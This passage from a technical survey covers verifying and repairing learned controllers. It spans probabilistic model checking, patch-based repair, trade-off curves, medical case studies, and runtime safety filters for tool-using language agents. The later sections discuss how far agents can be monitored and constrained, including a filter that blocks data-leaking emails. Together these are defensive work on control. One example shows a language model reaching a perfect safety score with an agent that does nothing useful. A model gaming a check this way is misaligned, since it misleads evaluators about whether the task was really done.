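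The computed probability is as reliable as for any other policy that COOL-MC checks, but the editing is not guaranteed to succeed within the allowed number of rounds. Only one of the 24 runs needed repair guided by the checker, so there is little evidence that such repair works. Gross suggests using the method on policies trained by reinforcement learning but has not tested this. Repairing those policies would probably be harder, because the language model in these experiments also receives its own notes on what the neurons do, and a trained network has no such notes.

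The networks are very small. The taxi network has about 1,600 weights, compared with more than 130,000 in the platelet network. Even at this size, 40 of the language models' 95 answers had the wrong shape, usually because a matrix had one or two rows too many or too few. The second step also needs an MDP small enough for Storm to solve completely. Engineers who have such a model could use Storm's best policy as a table, unless they need a network for some other reason.

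### Patching only the cells that cause a failure

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that repairs a controller without changing its trained weights. It works on controllers that take the same action everywhere in a cell, like those of Jin and colleagues. The controllers in the experiments can be trained by gradient descent and are equivalent to circuits of small lookup tables. A patch detects the cells that need repair and adds a stored correction to the controller's output there, leaving the output in all other cells unchanged.

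The hard part is finding out which cells to patch, since the decision that caused a crash may have come many steps earlier. For example, a car that approaches an obstacle at 10 metres per second and can slow down by at most 5 metres per second each second needs 10 metres to stop. If it is 8 metres away, no action will help, so the repair has to make it brake sooner. ReachECO does this as follows:

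1. Starting from the permitted starting states, it computes boxes that contain every state the system could reach at each step.
2. If the action in a box could lead to an unsafe state, it tries other actions for that box.
3. If none of them works, it goes back one step and looks for an action that leaves a safe choice in every box that could follow. It keeps going back until it finds one.
4. A solver picks one action for each affected cell. The choices must satisfy all the conditions found so far, and the solver tries to stay close to the original controller.
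5. ReachECO recomputes the boxes from the earliest step that the patch affects, and repeats the repair if it finds another possible failure.

ReachECO checks the controller again after every patch. If the boxes stop covering new states, the controller is safe forever. Otherwise, ReachECO can certify it up to a chosen number of steps. It returns "unknown" if there is no way to avoid a possible failure even from the start.

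This guarantee is worst-case, meaning that no run from the starting region enters an unsafe state, provided the equations for the system are correct. ReachECO doesn't compute a crash probability and can't use a limit such as 0.03. If it treated every random outcome in the two-route example as possible, it would return "unknown", because both routes can end in a crash.

Kresse and colleagues certified all nine controllers they tried, on three benchmarks. Five of the controllers were designed to keep a car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. All five are now certified safe with no time limit, and their mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

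Three more controllers steered a spacecraft to a docking point. Certifying them required following the boxes for more than 850 steps and took between 15 minutes and just over an hour. One needed no changes and another needed changes in five cells, and their rewards stayed the same. The third had been safe in only 75.9% of simulated runs from the starting region. ReachECO changed 3,309 of that controller's cells, less than 0.001% of the total, and the controller's reward rose from 3.003 to 3.060.

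The last controller drove a car around two obstacles. It had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible failure after three steps. ReachECO fixed it in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. Simulated runs almost never visit some of those cells, so the repair may have removed a real but rare failure, or one that appeared only because the boxes are larger than the true set of reachable states.

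Kresse and colleagues compared several repair methods on the car-following task. Some received the exact set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, while others received only the information that a collision is unsafe.

| Method | Knows when a crash is unavoidable | Certified safe | Seconds | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | yes | 2 | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning the same kind of controller | yes | yes | 25 | 96.9% |
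| Fine-tuning an ordinary network | yes | yes | 1,760 | 47.8% |
| Adding a patch network to an ordinary network | yes | no | 88 | 1.2% |
| ReachECO | no | yes | 19 | 12.6% |
| Further reinforcement learning with a safety objective | no | no | 47 | 41.4% |

Fine-tuning could produce a certified controller, but it changed far more of the behaviour than ReachECO did. The patch network changed the behaviour least, partly because the original network was already safer, but the verifier could not handle the patched network. Further reinforcement learning produced no controller that was safe in every simulated run, and in some cases the reward fell sharply.

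ReachECO took 19 seconds without the extra information, but it relied on another hint. Kresse and colleagues allowed only full braking as an alternative, because trying 11 different actions per box took too long on this problem. Full braking suits a car that follows another car, but many tasks have no single action that is always the safe choice. The systems they tested also have few variables, and they name larger systems as the most important remaining challenge.

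A similar patch could apply a probabilistic repair, with the robot using the table from greedy repair in the changed states and the network everywhere else. Engineers could build and check the chain for this combination too. This would avoid the errors that occur when a network is trained to imitate the table, but it works only if the robot can tell which of the table's states it is in.

### Choosing a repair

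The choice depends mainly on the type of requirement, the model and the size of the network. A sensible order is:

1. **Check that a repair is possible.** If the `Pmin` query returns a value above the limit, no change to the network will be enough.
2. **Override individual states if there are only a few.** Use a counterexample to find the states with risky actions. The robot with two routes needs a new action probability only in s0, so retraining its whole network would be an unnecessary risk.
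3. **Use ReachECO if no failure is acceptable.** This requires equations for the system and a controller that works on cells. Engineers with an ordinary network would first have to train a new controller of this type.
4. **Try a language model if the network is tiny and a PRISM model exists.** A bad edit costs only time, because Storm checks every version.
5. **Otherwise, retrain.** Include failures from all earlier rounds, and mix in examples of normal behaviour so that the network is less likely to forget it.

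After each change, engineers should check the complete controller the robot will use, including any patches and fallback rules, against every requirement. They should keep the best version so far and limit the number of repair rounds. If no version passes and Storm can solve the MDP, they can use the policy that achieves `Pmin` for the failed requirement, after checking that it also reaches the goal.

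## What a repair costs in task performance

Lowering the robot's crash probability from 4.6% to 3% makes its trips longer, because the detour is slower than the passage. Engineers can judge such a repair by measuring how much the policy changes, how much reward the robot loses, and whether any previously safe situation has become dangerous. These can vary independently, so even a small change to the policy can greatly reduce the reward or make a safe situation dangerous.

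### Policy change, lost reward and lost safety

Let e(s) be the expected number of steps from state s until the run ends at the goal or in a crash. It is 0 once the run has ended. In every other state,

e(s) = 1 + Σ P(s, s′) · e(s′)

where the 1 counts the current step. If the robot takes the passage with probability q, the equations are

e0 = 1 + q·e1 + (1 − q)·e2

e1 = 1 + 0.05·e0

e2 = 1 + 0.49·e2

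The last one gives e2 = 1/0.51 = 1.96, and substitution gives

e0(q) = (2.96 − 0.96q) / (1 − 0.05q)

The table also shows the discounted return, with 1 point for the goal, nothing for a crash and a discount factor of 0.9.

| Policy | Crash probability | Expected steps | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the passage | 0.0526 | 2.11 | 0.844 |
| Original | 0.0458 | 2.28 | 0.836 |
| Repaired to 3% | 0.0300 | 2.69 | 0.817 |
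| Repaired to 2.5% | 0.0250 | 2.82 | 0.811 |
| Always the detour | 0.0196 | 2.96 | 0.805 |

The repair to 3% makes runs 18% longer but lowers the return by only 2%, so the size of the performance loss depends on the measure used.

The size of the policy change does not predict either figure. If the building had two identical detours, a robot that switched from one to the other would follow a very different policy but perform just as well. A repair can also change the robot's behaviour in only one state, s0, so that it waits there forever and never reaches the goal.

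A repair can also make a policy less safe in one situation while lowering its overall crash probability. Suppose one trip in 20 takes place at night, when the passage is empty and has a crash probability of only 0.01, while the unlit detour has a crash probability of 0.05 per step. The original policy always takes the passage at night and crashes on 1.1% of night trips. Engineers retrain the network to lower the daytime crash probability to 2.5%, but the retrained policy also takes the detour at night and crashes on 8.4% of night trips. The overall crash probability falls from 4.4% to 2.8%, which meets the 3% limit. Checking a separate formula for night trips would reveal the problem.

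### The best achievable trade-off

To find the fastest policy that meets the limit, let u be the average number of times per run that the robot enters the passage, and w the same for the detour. The robot chooses once at the start and again after each return from the passage, so u + w = 1 + 0.05u. Both quantities of interest are sums over these visits:

crash probability = 0.05u + 0.0196w = 0.0196 + 0.0314u

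expected steps = (u + w) + u + 1.96w = 2.96 − 0.813u

Using the passage more often means fewer steps but more crashes, so the best policy uses it as often as the limit allows. At a crash probability of 0.03, u is 0.331 and the expected number of steps is 2.69. The least-cost repair produced the same policy, because the robot has only one choice to adjust. The trade-off curve is a straight line, and each additional percentage point of crash probability reduces the expected number of steps by 0.26.

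The same calculation works for larger MDPs. Each pair of state and action has one unknown, which is the average number of times the agent takes that action in that state. The visits entering and leaving a state must balance. Crash probability and total reward are both linear in the unknowns, so maximising reward under a crash limit is a linear program. Dividing an action's count by the total for its state gives the probability of taking that action in that state.

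*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) uses linear programming in this way to check several requirements at once, in time polynomial in the size of the MDP. It also studies the *Pareto curve*, the set of achievable combinations where no policy can do better on one requirement without doing worse on another. Deterministic policies achieve the curve's corners, and randomising between them gives the points in between. The number of corners can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of states, so software usually approximates the curve.

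*Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) describes three kinds of query. An achievability query checks whether some policy meets all the limits, a numerical query optimises one quantity within limits on the others, and a Pareto query computes the curve of best trade-offs between the objectives. The paper's method repeatedly optimises a weighted sum of the objectives. Each solution gives a point on the curve and a line that no policy can cross, which are used to choose the next weights. The method was up to 150 times faster than linear programming and could handle models more than ten times larger.

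For the robot, the weighted sum is the number of steps plus a penalty for crashing. With a penalty below 25.9 steps, the best policy always takes the passage, and with a higher one it always takes the detour. At exactly 25.9, every mixture of the two is equally good. If engineers tune only the crash penalty, the optimal policy's risk therefore jumps from 5.3% to 2.0%. To get close to 3%, they need an explicit limit and a randomised policy. If the robot has to take the same route every time, only the detour meets the limit, and the average rises to 2.96 steps.

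A neural network may not be able to reach the curve, because it uses the same weights for every state. The curve still gives the best possible result for comparison, provided Storm or PRISM can solve the MDP.

### Four objectives for a driving agent

Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, applied this kind of analysis to a driving agent in a highway simulator. The agent drives badly when there is a delay between its observations and its actions, so the researchers added a switch that hands control to a simple rule-based controller after a delay of 0.1 or 0.2 seconds. There are two such controllers, which gives the switch four settings, and a policy can choose among them at random.

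Limits were set on the cost of running the controllers and on the probabilities of three events: a time to collision below about 14.5 seconds, a gap of less than about 4 seconds to the car ahead, and a lane departure. Model checking showed that a policy could meet one set of limits but that none could meet a slightly stricter set, although each of the stricter limits was achievable alone. A new type of query, which can also enforce hard limits, was then used to find the mixture of settings that came closest to the stricter set.

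In simulation with an average delay of 0.2 seconds, this mixture reduced the probability of a short time to collision from 10% to 4% and that of a short gap from 50% to 22%. But lane departures rose from 11.5% to 17.2%, because the rule-based controllers use only the gap and the time to collision. The model had predicted these results almost exactly, but many of its probabilities came from the same simulator, which makes the agreement less impressive.

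The lowest lane-departure probability for any mixture was 16.4%, so no choice of settings could match the agent without the switch. The trade-off curve omitted the option of never switching because the model didn't include it. At an average delay of 0.1 seconds, the switch raised the agent's lane-departure probability from 0.6% to 4.1% and made short times to collision slightly more likely.

### The smallest change is not always the cheapest

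When a repair can adjust several of a policy's choices, the smallest repair can reduce task performance much more than necessary. Suppose a robot passes two junctions and has to lower its crash probability by 0.016. At junction A, switching completely from the passage to the detour lowers the probability by 0.04 and adds 2 steps. At junction B, the same switch lowers it by 0.02 and adds only 0.2 steps.

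The repair with the smallest sum of squared changes shifts 0.32 of the probability at A and 0.16 at B, which adds 0.67 steps. The fastest repair shifts 0.8 at B and none at A, which adds 0.16 steps, about a quarter as many. A numerical query measures this difference before anyone decides to use the repair.

Some repairs don't reduce task performance. For example, when Kresse and colleagues repaired car-following controllers with ReachECO, the controllers' reward increased. This is possible when another policy is both safer and better at the task than the original.

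A small change still makes sense if the model leaves out something the old policy does well, or if nobody knows the original reward. Engineers can also look for a small change that meets a performance requirement. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) starts from a recorded run with too little reward and looks for the fewest action changes that guarantee a chosen expected reward in the worst case. According to *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025), Kobialka and colleagues do something similar for the probability of reaching desirable states.

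### Imitating a safety controller with little deviation

In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) start with a trained network and a safety controller. Before each action, the controller uses a model of the system to check whether a safe sequence of actions could follow. If not, it substitutes another action. In their driving experiment this took 0.39 seconds on average, compared with 0.0003 seconds for running the network. Frequent switching also makes the motion jerky, so they wanted a network that rarely needs correction.

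Their simpler method, *naive repair*, runs the network and the safety controller together, trains the network on the recorded actions, and repeats until the safety controller no longer intervenes. To see what the interventions can cost, suppose that each step of the task costs between 0 and 1 and that the original policy is optimal. The extra cost over H steps is then at most

ε₁H + ε₂(H − 1) + ε₃H(H − 1)/2

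where ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are the probabilities of at least one, two and three interventions in a run. With H = 100 and ε₃ = 0.02, the last term is already 99, about as much as a whole run can cost. The formula therefore warns that repeated interventions may be expensive, but it is too loose to predict the actual loss.

*Minimally deviating repair* starts with the safe runs from naive repair. An optimiser adjusts each run to bring its actions closer to the original network's, while keeping the run safe and consistent with the model's dynamics. The network trains on the adjusted runs, and naive repair removes any new interventions. The process stops when the difference from the original actions no longer shrinks.

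In the first test, a car had to climb out of a valley without exceeding a speed of 0.02 at the top. The original policy took 83.8 steps on average but always arrived too fast. Naive repair raised the average by 5.5 steps to 89.3, while minimally deviating repair raised it by only 1.1 steps to 84.9. The policy produced by minimally deviating repair met the speed limit in all runs without any interventions.

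The second test was a simulated roundabout with a frictionless patch of road. The network had learned from human driving at 8 metres per second. If the car left its lane, it had to return within 5 seconds.

| Controller | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from lane centre (m) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no ice | 8.0 | 7.1 | 0.27 | 396 |
| Original, ice | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 420 |
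| Original with safety controller, ice | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 454 |
| Naive repair, ice | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 440 |
| Minimally deviating repair, ice | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 | 413 |

The original network skidded out of the lane and didn't recover. Both repaired networks returned to the lane by themselves, although the safety controller's model of the car was approximate. The minimally deviating network was also faster and stayed closer to the centre.

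Zhou and colleagues then removed the ice. The naively repaired car still steered inwards where the ice had been and briefly crossed the inner lane boundary, while the other car stayed in its lane. So naive repair had damaged behaviour that was fine before. The crossing might not have violated the formal requirement, which allows the car 5 seconds to return to its lane.

The evidence for safety is that the safety controller didn't intervene in the recorded runs, with only 10 runs per round in the driving test. Zhou and colleagues did not compute a failure probability. Their method also fails if naive repair can't produce a set of safe runs to start from.

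### Protecting starting states that are already safe

Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025), in *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation*, make the old safe behaviour a constraint. Their method, ISAR, works like this:

1. Divide the possible starting states into small regions and run the verifier Verisig on each. ISAR protects every region that Verisig certifies.
2. Simulate 100 starting states from each region. A region needs repair if any of them fails.
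3. Choose the failed region that is closest to success and make small random changes to the network's weights. Keep changes that improve the safety margin there, and occasionally a worse one to avoid getting stuck. Reject any change that makes a sampled state in a protected region fail.
4. Protect the regions that no longer fail, and continue with the next one.
5. Run Verisig on all regions again at the end.

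*Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (2023) reports tests of ISAR on an underwater vehicle that must stay between two distances from a pipe for 30 seconds, and on a car that must reach the top of a hill within 110 seconds. The counts below come from this paper, which is the conference version. "Unprotected" means ISAR's search without the safeguards for certified regions.

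| Task and network | Certified regions | Undecided regions | Failed regions | Certificates lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, original | 141 | 963 | 896 | – |
| Vehicle, ISAR | 173 | 1,661 | 166 | 0 |
| Vehicle, unprotected | 132 | 1,702 | 166 | 9 |
| Car, original | 366 | 11 | 523 | – |
| Car, ISAR | 469 | 21 | 410 | 0 |
| Car, unprotected | 485 | 52 | 363 | 29 |

ISAR repaired 730 of the vehicle's 896 failed regions (81.4%) and 123 of the car's 523 (23.5%) without losing a certificate. Protecting the certificates meant fewer repairs for the car, since the unprotected search repaired 189 regions. The car first has to back up the opposite slope to gain momentum, and it is hard to train the network to do this without disturbing its other behaviour.

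A network can lose a certificate without becoming unsafe. The vehicle's nine lost regions all moved to the undecided group, where Verisig can't prove safety but the samples show no failure. For the car, the totals imply that at least 18 of the 29 lost regions contained real failures.

The totals also suggest a weakness in ISAR. Repairing 123 of the car's 523 failed regions should leave 400, but the table shows 410. Unless this is an error, 10 of the 11 undecided regions, which ISAR never protected, now contain failures. But Lu and colleagues report that all successful sampled states stayed successful, which suggests an error in the table.

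Lu and colleagues also compared ISAR with other repair methods. On the car task, reinforcement learning with the SAC algorithm repaired 23.9% of the failed regions but lost 89.1% of the certificates. Minimally deviating repair did worse, repairing 6.7% of the regions and losing about 90% of the certificates. But this result is weak evidence about the method of Zhou and colleagues, because the safety controller had found safe runs from only 2 of 8,173 failed starting states, which left hardly any training data. Lu and colleagues also describe the method as keeping the network's parameters close to the original, whereas Zhou and colleagues keep its actions close. On the vehicle task, minimally deviating repair lost no certificates but repaired fewer regions than ISAR.

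ISAR's repair took 26 minutes for the vehicle and 6 minutes for the car. Verification took about 6 minutes per region for the vehicle and 33 for the car, so one pass over all regions takes about 200 processor hours for the vehicle and 490 for the car, although the regions can run in parallel. After repair, neither network met its requirement from every starting state. Lu and colleagues did not measure reward separately from the requirement, so their results don't show how efficiently the repaired networks perform the task.

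### When to retrain from scratch

Retraining is the better choice when the policy lacks a skill it needs to meet the requirement. The car's original network failed in 523 of 900 regions, and ISAR left most of these failures unrepaired. A new training run can start with a suitable reward and many examples of the missing manoeuvre, and it isn't constrained by the old network's behaviour. Retraining is also better if the reward was wrong or the network's input lacks a variable needed to recognise danger.

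A large gap between the repaired policy and the trade-off curve is another reason to retrain. In the example with two junctions, the smallest repair wastes about half a step per run. This may not justify a new training run for one robot, but it could for a large fleet. Engineers should first check whether another repair closes the gap, as changing only junction B would in this example.

Repair by fine-tuning can also go on for many rounds without success. Kresse and colleagues note that it guarantees neither termination nor progress. If each round breaks something that the previous one fixed, retraining from scratch may take less work, especially when a fast simulator and the original training set-up are available.

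Retraining on real hardware risks accidents. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that avoiding them requires cautious exploration, which can prevent the agent from finding a faster or safer route. This makes repair worthwhile for a robot that already works in most situations. Retraining also discards any certificates for the old network. If the robot only needs to adapt to a new task, a method like *SafeAdapt* (2026) may avoid this, as it aims to maximise the return on the new task while keeping the policy provably safe on the old one.

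## Whether the method works beyond small robot tasks

If each variable is divided into ten cells, six variables give a million states. Twenty-four variables, roughly the positions and speeds of twelve joints, give 10²⁴ states. Storing one byte per state would take a trillion terabytes. COOL-MC built its million-state chain for the collision task at about 320 states per second, and at that speed 10²⁴ states would take about 100 trillion years. A computer with a thousand times the speed and memory could handle only three more variables.

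### Ways to shrink the model

Most combinations of variable values never occur, so it helps to build only the states the policy can reach. In the platelet study, the variables' ranges allow 12.4 billion combinations. The model's rules leave 1,684,220 of them, and the trained policy reaches 5,209. But the result holds only for that policy and that starting state. The saving also depends on the environment. In the sepsis study, the policy can reach all 717 states, and fixing its actions reduces only the number of transitions, from 112,821 to 35,045.

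Engineers can also leave out variables or measure them more coarsely. The platelet model counts stock in units of four real pools of platelets, and counting single pools would give about 3,500 times as many combinations. These simplifications introduce error when they merge states that behave differently. Learning a latent model automates the choice of what to keep, but the error bounds for such models have so far been too loose to guarantee anything.

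A third option is to check parts of the system separately. Four groups of six variables have only four million states in total. If the groups don't affect each other and each fails with probability 0.01, the whole system fails with probability 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. But a robot's joints do affect each other, so the model of one leg has to include everything the rest of the body might do. The resulting bound on the failure probability can be far above the true value.

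Sampling avoids the problem of size because the number of runs it needs doesn't depend on the number of states. However, estimating very small probabilities still takes millions of runs. Sampling also gives only a single estimate for the whole run, but greedy repair needs the risk of every state.

### Platelet orders and sepsis treatment

Two studies from early 2026 applied COOL-MC to healthcare. The platelet study, *COOL-MC*, models a regional blood bank in the Netherlands. Platelets keep for about five days, so large orders lead to waste and small ones to shortages. The state consists of the weekday, the stock at each of five ages, the pending order, and a marker for whether an order or a day's demand comes next. Demand is random and its average varies by weekday, based on the blood bank's figures of about 144 pools per week.

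The check covers 200 steps, or 100 days at two steps per day. In that time the trained policy lets the stock run out with probability 0.029 and fills the store completely with probability 0.0105. A further query showed that in about half of the cases where the stock runs out, it never fell below five units beforehand, so staff would get no warning.

The first figure probably understates the shortages, because the formula covers only states with no stock. An order placed one day arrives before the next day's stock is counted. If demand exceeds the stock while an order is pending, some patients go without platelets, but the delivery refills the shelf before the count, so the shortage isn't recorded as a failure. Checking for unmet demand would require a separate label.

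The chain can also show what the policy relies on. When Gross disconnected the network's input for the freshest stock and rebuilt the chain, the probability of running empty rose by a factor of about 11. Replacing every order of 14 units with an order of 6 lowered that probability only from 0.029 to 0.0287, although the policy orders 14 units in 11.8% of its reachable states. Gross concludes that the policy places these orders when it already has plenty of stock. Alternatively, the policy may rarely visit those states, since the 11.8% figure does not measure how often they occur.

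In the sepsis study, Gross used an existing benchmark built from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients. The benchmark sorts patients' conditions into 716 clusters. An extra starting state leads to these clusters according to how patients arrived at the hospital. At each step, the policy picks one of 25 actions, each combining one of five doses of intravenous fluids with one of five doses of drugs that raise blood pressure.

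Storm found that the best policy in this model has a survival probability of 0.8751 and the worst 0.633. At best, 46.7% of patients survive without ever entering a state of severe organ dysfunction. The trained policy also reached 0.8751, as expected, because the network first learned to copy the best policy that Storm had computed, and during further training a shield replaced any action that was not among the best. The check therefore confirms that the network learned what it was taught, but not that reinforcement learning finds good treatments unaided.

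The policy depends mainly on the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours, which was the most important input in 93.4% of states. This dependence can't be seen from the survival probability. Gross suspects that the policy continues or adjusts the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, which might work badly outside the model.

### Why a checked policy is not a checked treatment

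In a model fitted to medical records, the effect of severe illness can appear to be an effect of treatment. Suppose a cluster contains equal numbers of mild and severe cases, and the recorded measurements don't distinguish them. Mild cases survive with probability 0.9 and severe ones with probability 0.5, whatever the dose. Doctors can see which patients look worse, so they give the high dose to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

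| Dose | Survival in the records | Survival if everyone gets this dose |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Low | 0.82 | 0.70 |

A model built from these records gives the low dose a survival probability of 0.82. The model checker would compute that figure without numerical error and recommend the low dose, even though the dose does not affect survival. More records of the same kind would not help. To learn the effect of the dose, researchers would need a trial, or measurements that separate the two groups.

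There are also few sepsis records for a model of this size. Its 716 conditions and 25 actions give 17,900 combinations, about one per patient, although each patient contributes several steps. The records date from 2001 to 2012, and treatment has changed since. Gross repeats the creators' warning that nobody should use the benchmark to guide medical practice.

The platelet model is less doubtful because patients' demand for platelets doesn't depend on how many the blood bank orders, and the rules for ageing and delivery are simple enough to write down. The main uncertainty is whether future demand will follow the same distribution. Engineers can test the effect of a shift in demand by changing the averages and repeating the check.

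### Cameras, memory and several agents

The model doesn't need a state for every image a policy could receive. There are more than 10^16,000 possible grey images of 84 by 84 pixels, a common input size for agents that play Atari games, but COOL-MC can convert a model state into a different input for the policy, as it does with the 47 clinical measurements. For a simulated game, a program that draws one image per state would be enough.

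A real camera can produce many images of the same situation, and the policy may act differently on each. Engineers could estimate how often the policy picks each action in a given state and treat the policy as stochastic. This assumes that mistakes in successive images are independent. If a dirty lens causes the same mistake 50 times in a row, the resulting Markov chain will give long series of mistakes far too low a probability.

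Memory also increases the number of states. A recurrent network with 64 memory values has 2⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, memory states even if engineers distinguish only two levels of each value. Marzari and colleagues note that the network can reach only some of these states, depending on its policy and past inputs. Existing methods usually can't identify which ones, so they may report failures that no real history could produce.

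On the 10×10 grid, each additional agent multiplies the number of states by 100. A fourth moving object would give 100 million states, and Storm already failed with three million on a laptop. Checking each agent separately would take much less computation, but Marzari and colleagues leave open when this is enough to make a team safe. Suppose two robots each enter a crossing whenever they see that it is empty. Each is safe if the other waits, but they collide if they arrive together. Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that language agents can also be safe on their own but unsafe as a group.

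### Checking a language model as the policy

In 2025, Gross and colleagues used their prompt-based method to check five small language models on the taxi, frozen lake and stock market tasks. The table compares some of the results with those of networks trained by reinforcement learning.

| Failure | Policy | Probability | States | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi runs out of fuel | Llama 3.2 | 1 | 11 | 13 |
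| Taxi runs out of fuel | Gemma 3 | 0 | 11 | 21 |
| Taxi runs out of fuel | Trained network | 0 | 252 | 5 |
| Agent falls into the lake | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.98 | 17 | 15,276 |
| Agent falls into the lake | Mistral | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Agent falls into the lake | Trained network | 0.18 | 14 | about 0 |
| Trader goes bankrupt | Llama 3.2 | 0.15 | 691 | 678 |
| Trader goes bankrupt | Gemma 3 | 0 | 94 | 133 |
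| Trader goes bankrupt | Trained network | 0 | 130 | about 0 |

Mistral also got its perfect score on the lake with a robot that does nothing useful. The shortest route to the goal crosses seven tiles, so it can't fit in a chain with four states. The chain's states and ten transitions are consistent with an agent that keeps pushing against the top edge and only slips sideways along the first row. The taxi results are also hard to compare, because the prompt gave the language models the goal of reaching the gas station and never mentioned a passenger.

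The language model takes up most of the running time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, needed about 15 minutes per state on the lake task and ran out of time after five hours on the stock market task. Llama took about a second per state on the stock market task, and at that rate a million states would take more than 11 days.

Those models were weak even for 2025, and poor play is no longer the main obstacle. In Gross's later experiments, newer language models wrote small networks that achieved the best possible probability on the same three tasks. This also removes the delay, because the model checker runs the small network instead of querying the language model for every state. However, the environments have hardly grown, and the largest environment model in those experiments had 16,496 states.

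The 2025 method also needs a language model that answers from the current state alone and always gives the same answer to the same prompt. An agent that samples its answers produces a different Markov chain, and its risk may be much higher, as it was for the stochastic policy in Crazy Climber.

### What an open-ended language agent lacks

A language agent that browses the web, writes code and sends messages can't be described by a short list of states, because its next action can depend on the whole transcript so far. Language models read and write text in units called tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible transcripts of just 1,000 tokens. Hardly any transcript recurs, so engineers can't estimate transition probabilities by counting what follows each one.

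They can't write those probabilities down either. The rules of the frozen lake specify how often the agent slips, but no rules specify how a colleague will answer an email or what a web page will contain tomorrow. Some of these responses also depend on who is asking, and an attacker may choose them to cause harm.

Specifying the requirement is another difficulty. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a language agent typically has neither an environment model nor a safety specification to check against it. One can write a formula for "the agent deletes the database", but software generally cannot label the states in which "the agent's reasoning is correct".

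Franco and Gershenson also prove a more general limit. For agents that combine a language model with a general-purpose computer, no algorithm can predict in every case whether the agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. If the agent's context and running time are bounded, an algorithm can decide this, but the problem is PSPACE-complete. It is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known algorithm solves all such problems quickly.

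This rules out a single method that works for all agents, but not a proof about a particular agent, especially one that can use only a few simple tools. The same kind of limit applies to ordinary software, and engineers still prove useful things about individual programs.

### How far checks of whole runs have scaled

In their July 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues conclude that scalability is the main bottleneck for "multi-step" verification, which covers whole runs instead of single decisions. Only three of the methods in their comparison table are multi-step. Such methods also have no standard benchmarks, so it is hard to tell how much they have improved. They attribute the lack of benchmarks to the difficulty of modelling dynamics, uncertainty and requirements over time.

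Complicated requirements make the problem worse. To check a formula about the order of several events, software usually converts it into a small state machine that tracks which events have happened, then combines that machine with the model. The combined model can be exponentially larger than the original. A formula such as `F "crash"` avoids this increase in size.

Exact answers can take a long time to compute, even for single decisions. In one aircraft task in the survey, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find all the inputs for which a network makes an unsafe choice. Two approximate methods found about 90% of them in less than a second, with an error below 0.1%.

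Transformers, the type of network behind language models, add another difficulty. Many verification tools rely on a network being piecewise linear, as Bacci and Parker's constraints do, but a transformer isn't. It also takes in a history of varying length. COOL-MC avoids the first problem because it runs the network without analysing its weights, so it can check a transformer as easily as any other policy if there are few states. But COOL-MC doesn't reduce the number of states, and greedy repair made only partial progress even on a grid with a million states.

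Marzari and colleagues also argue that faster software alone won't be enough. Researchers still have to decide whether a guarantee should cover one environment or a set of possible ones, and what counts as a correct decision for a policy with memory.

### Modelling only what matters for safety

Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that shielding scales because a model used only for safety can leave out most of the task. Their model for a taxiing aircraft contains only the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. The shield that keeps both within limits is a table with about 1,100 entries.

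Such a model usually can't produce an induced Markov chain, because the policy's action may depend on variables the model leaves out. The software therefore computes the risk of every available action and blocks those that are too dangerous. The bound then holds for every policy that uses only the remaining actions, however large its network is.

Even these models grow quickly. Rieder and colleagues also built shields that keep a car at a safe distance on a highway. With two lanes and a fixed speed, the table had 358 entries. Allowing the speed to vary raised this to 3,553, and adding a third lane raised it to 232,216. Marzari and colleagues note that this kind of shielding has worked mainly in small, discrete environments.

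Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, apply the idea to language agents. They replace the transcript with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent can write files or is inside a protected folder. Ten facts give at most 1,024 states. A filter then lists the types of tool call that the agent may make in each state, and always allows it to stop and hand over to a person. The risk within k steps is the worst case over the permitted calls:

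V_k(s) = max Σ P(s, a, s′) · V_{k−1}(s′)

where the maximum covers every permitted call a. The language model doesn't appear in the formula, so engineers can replace it with a newer one without repeating the calculation.

Suppose an office agent can read customer records and send email. The model needs only three states: the agent has not read any records, it has read some, or it has sent customer data outside the company. The third state is unsafe. In an old log, only one in 500 emails to outsiders may have leaked data, but that rate depends on what the old language model wrote. To cover any future language model, engineers have to assume that every outside email sent after reading records can leak data. The worst-case risk is then 1 if the filter allows such emails and 0 if it blocks them. Blocking them also stops the agent from writing to customers about their own accounts.

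For calls with random results, Baheri and Wei estimate the transition probabilities from logs and allow for sampling error. After n recorded uses of a call with k possible results, the total difference between the estimated and true probabilities is at most

β = √((2/n) · ln((2^k − 2) · R/δ))

where R is the number of pairs of state and call, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. The worst case moves up to β/2 of the probability to the most dangerous result. With k = 3, R = 100, δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, this is 0.069. A call that never caused harm in 1,000 uses could therefore still count as 6.9% likely to cause harm. Bringing this down to 0.1% would take about 4.7 million uses.

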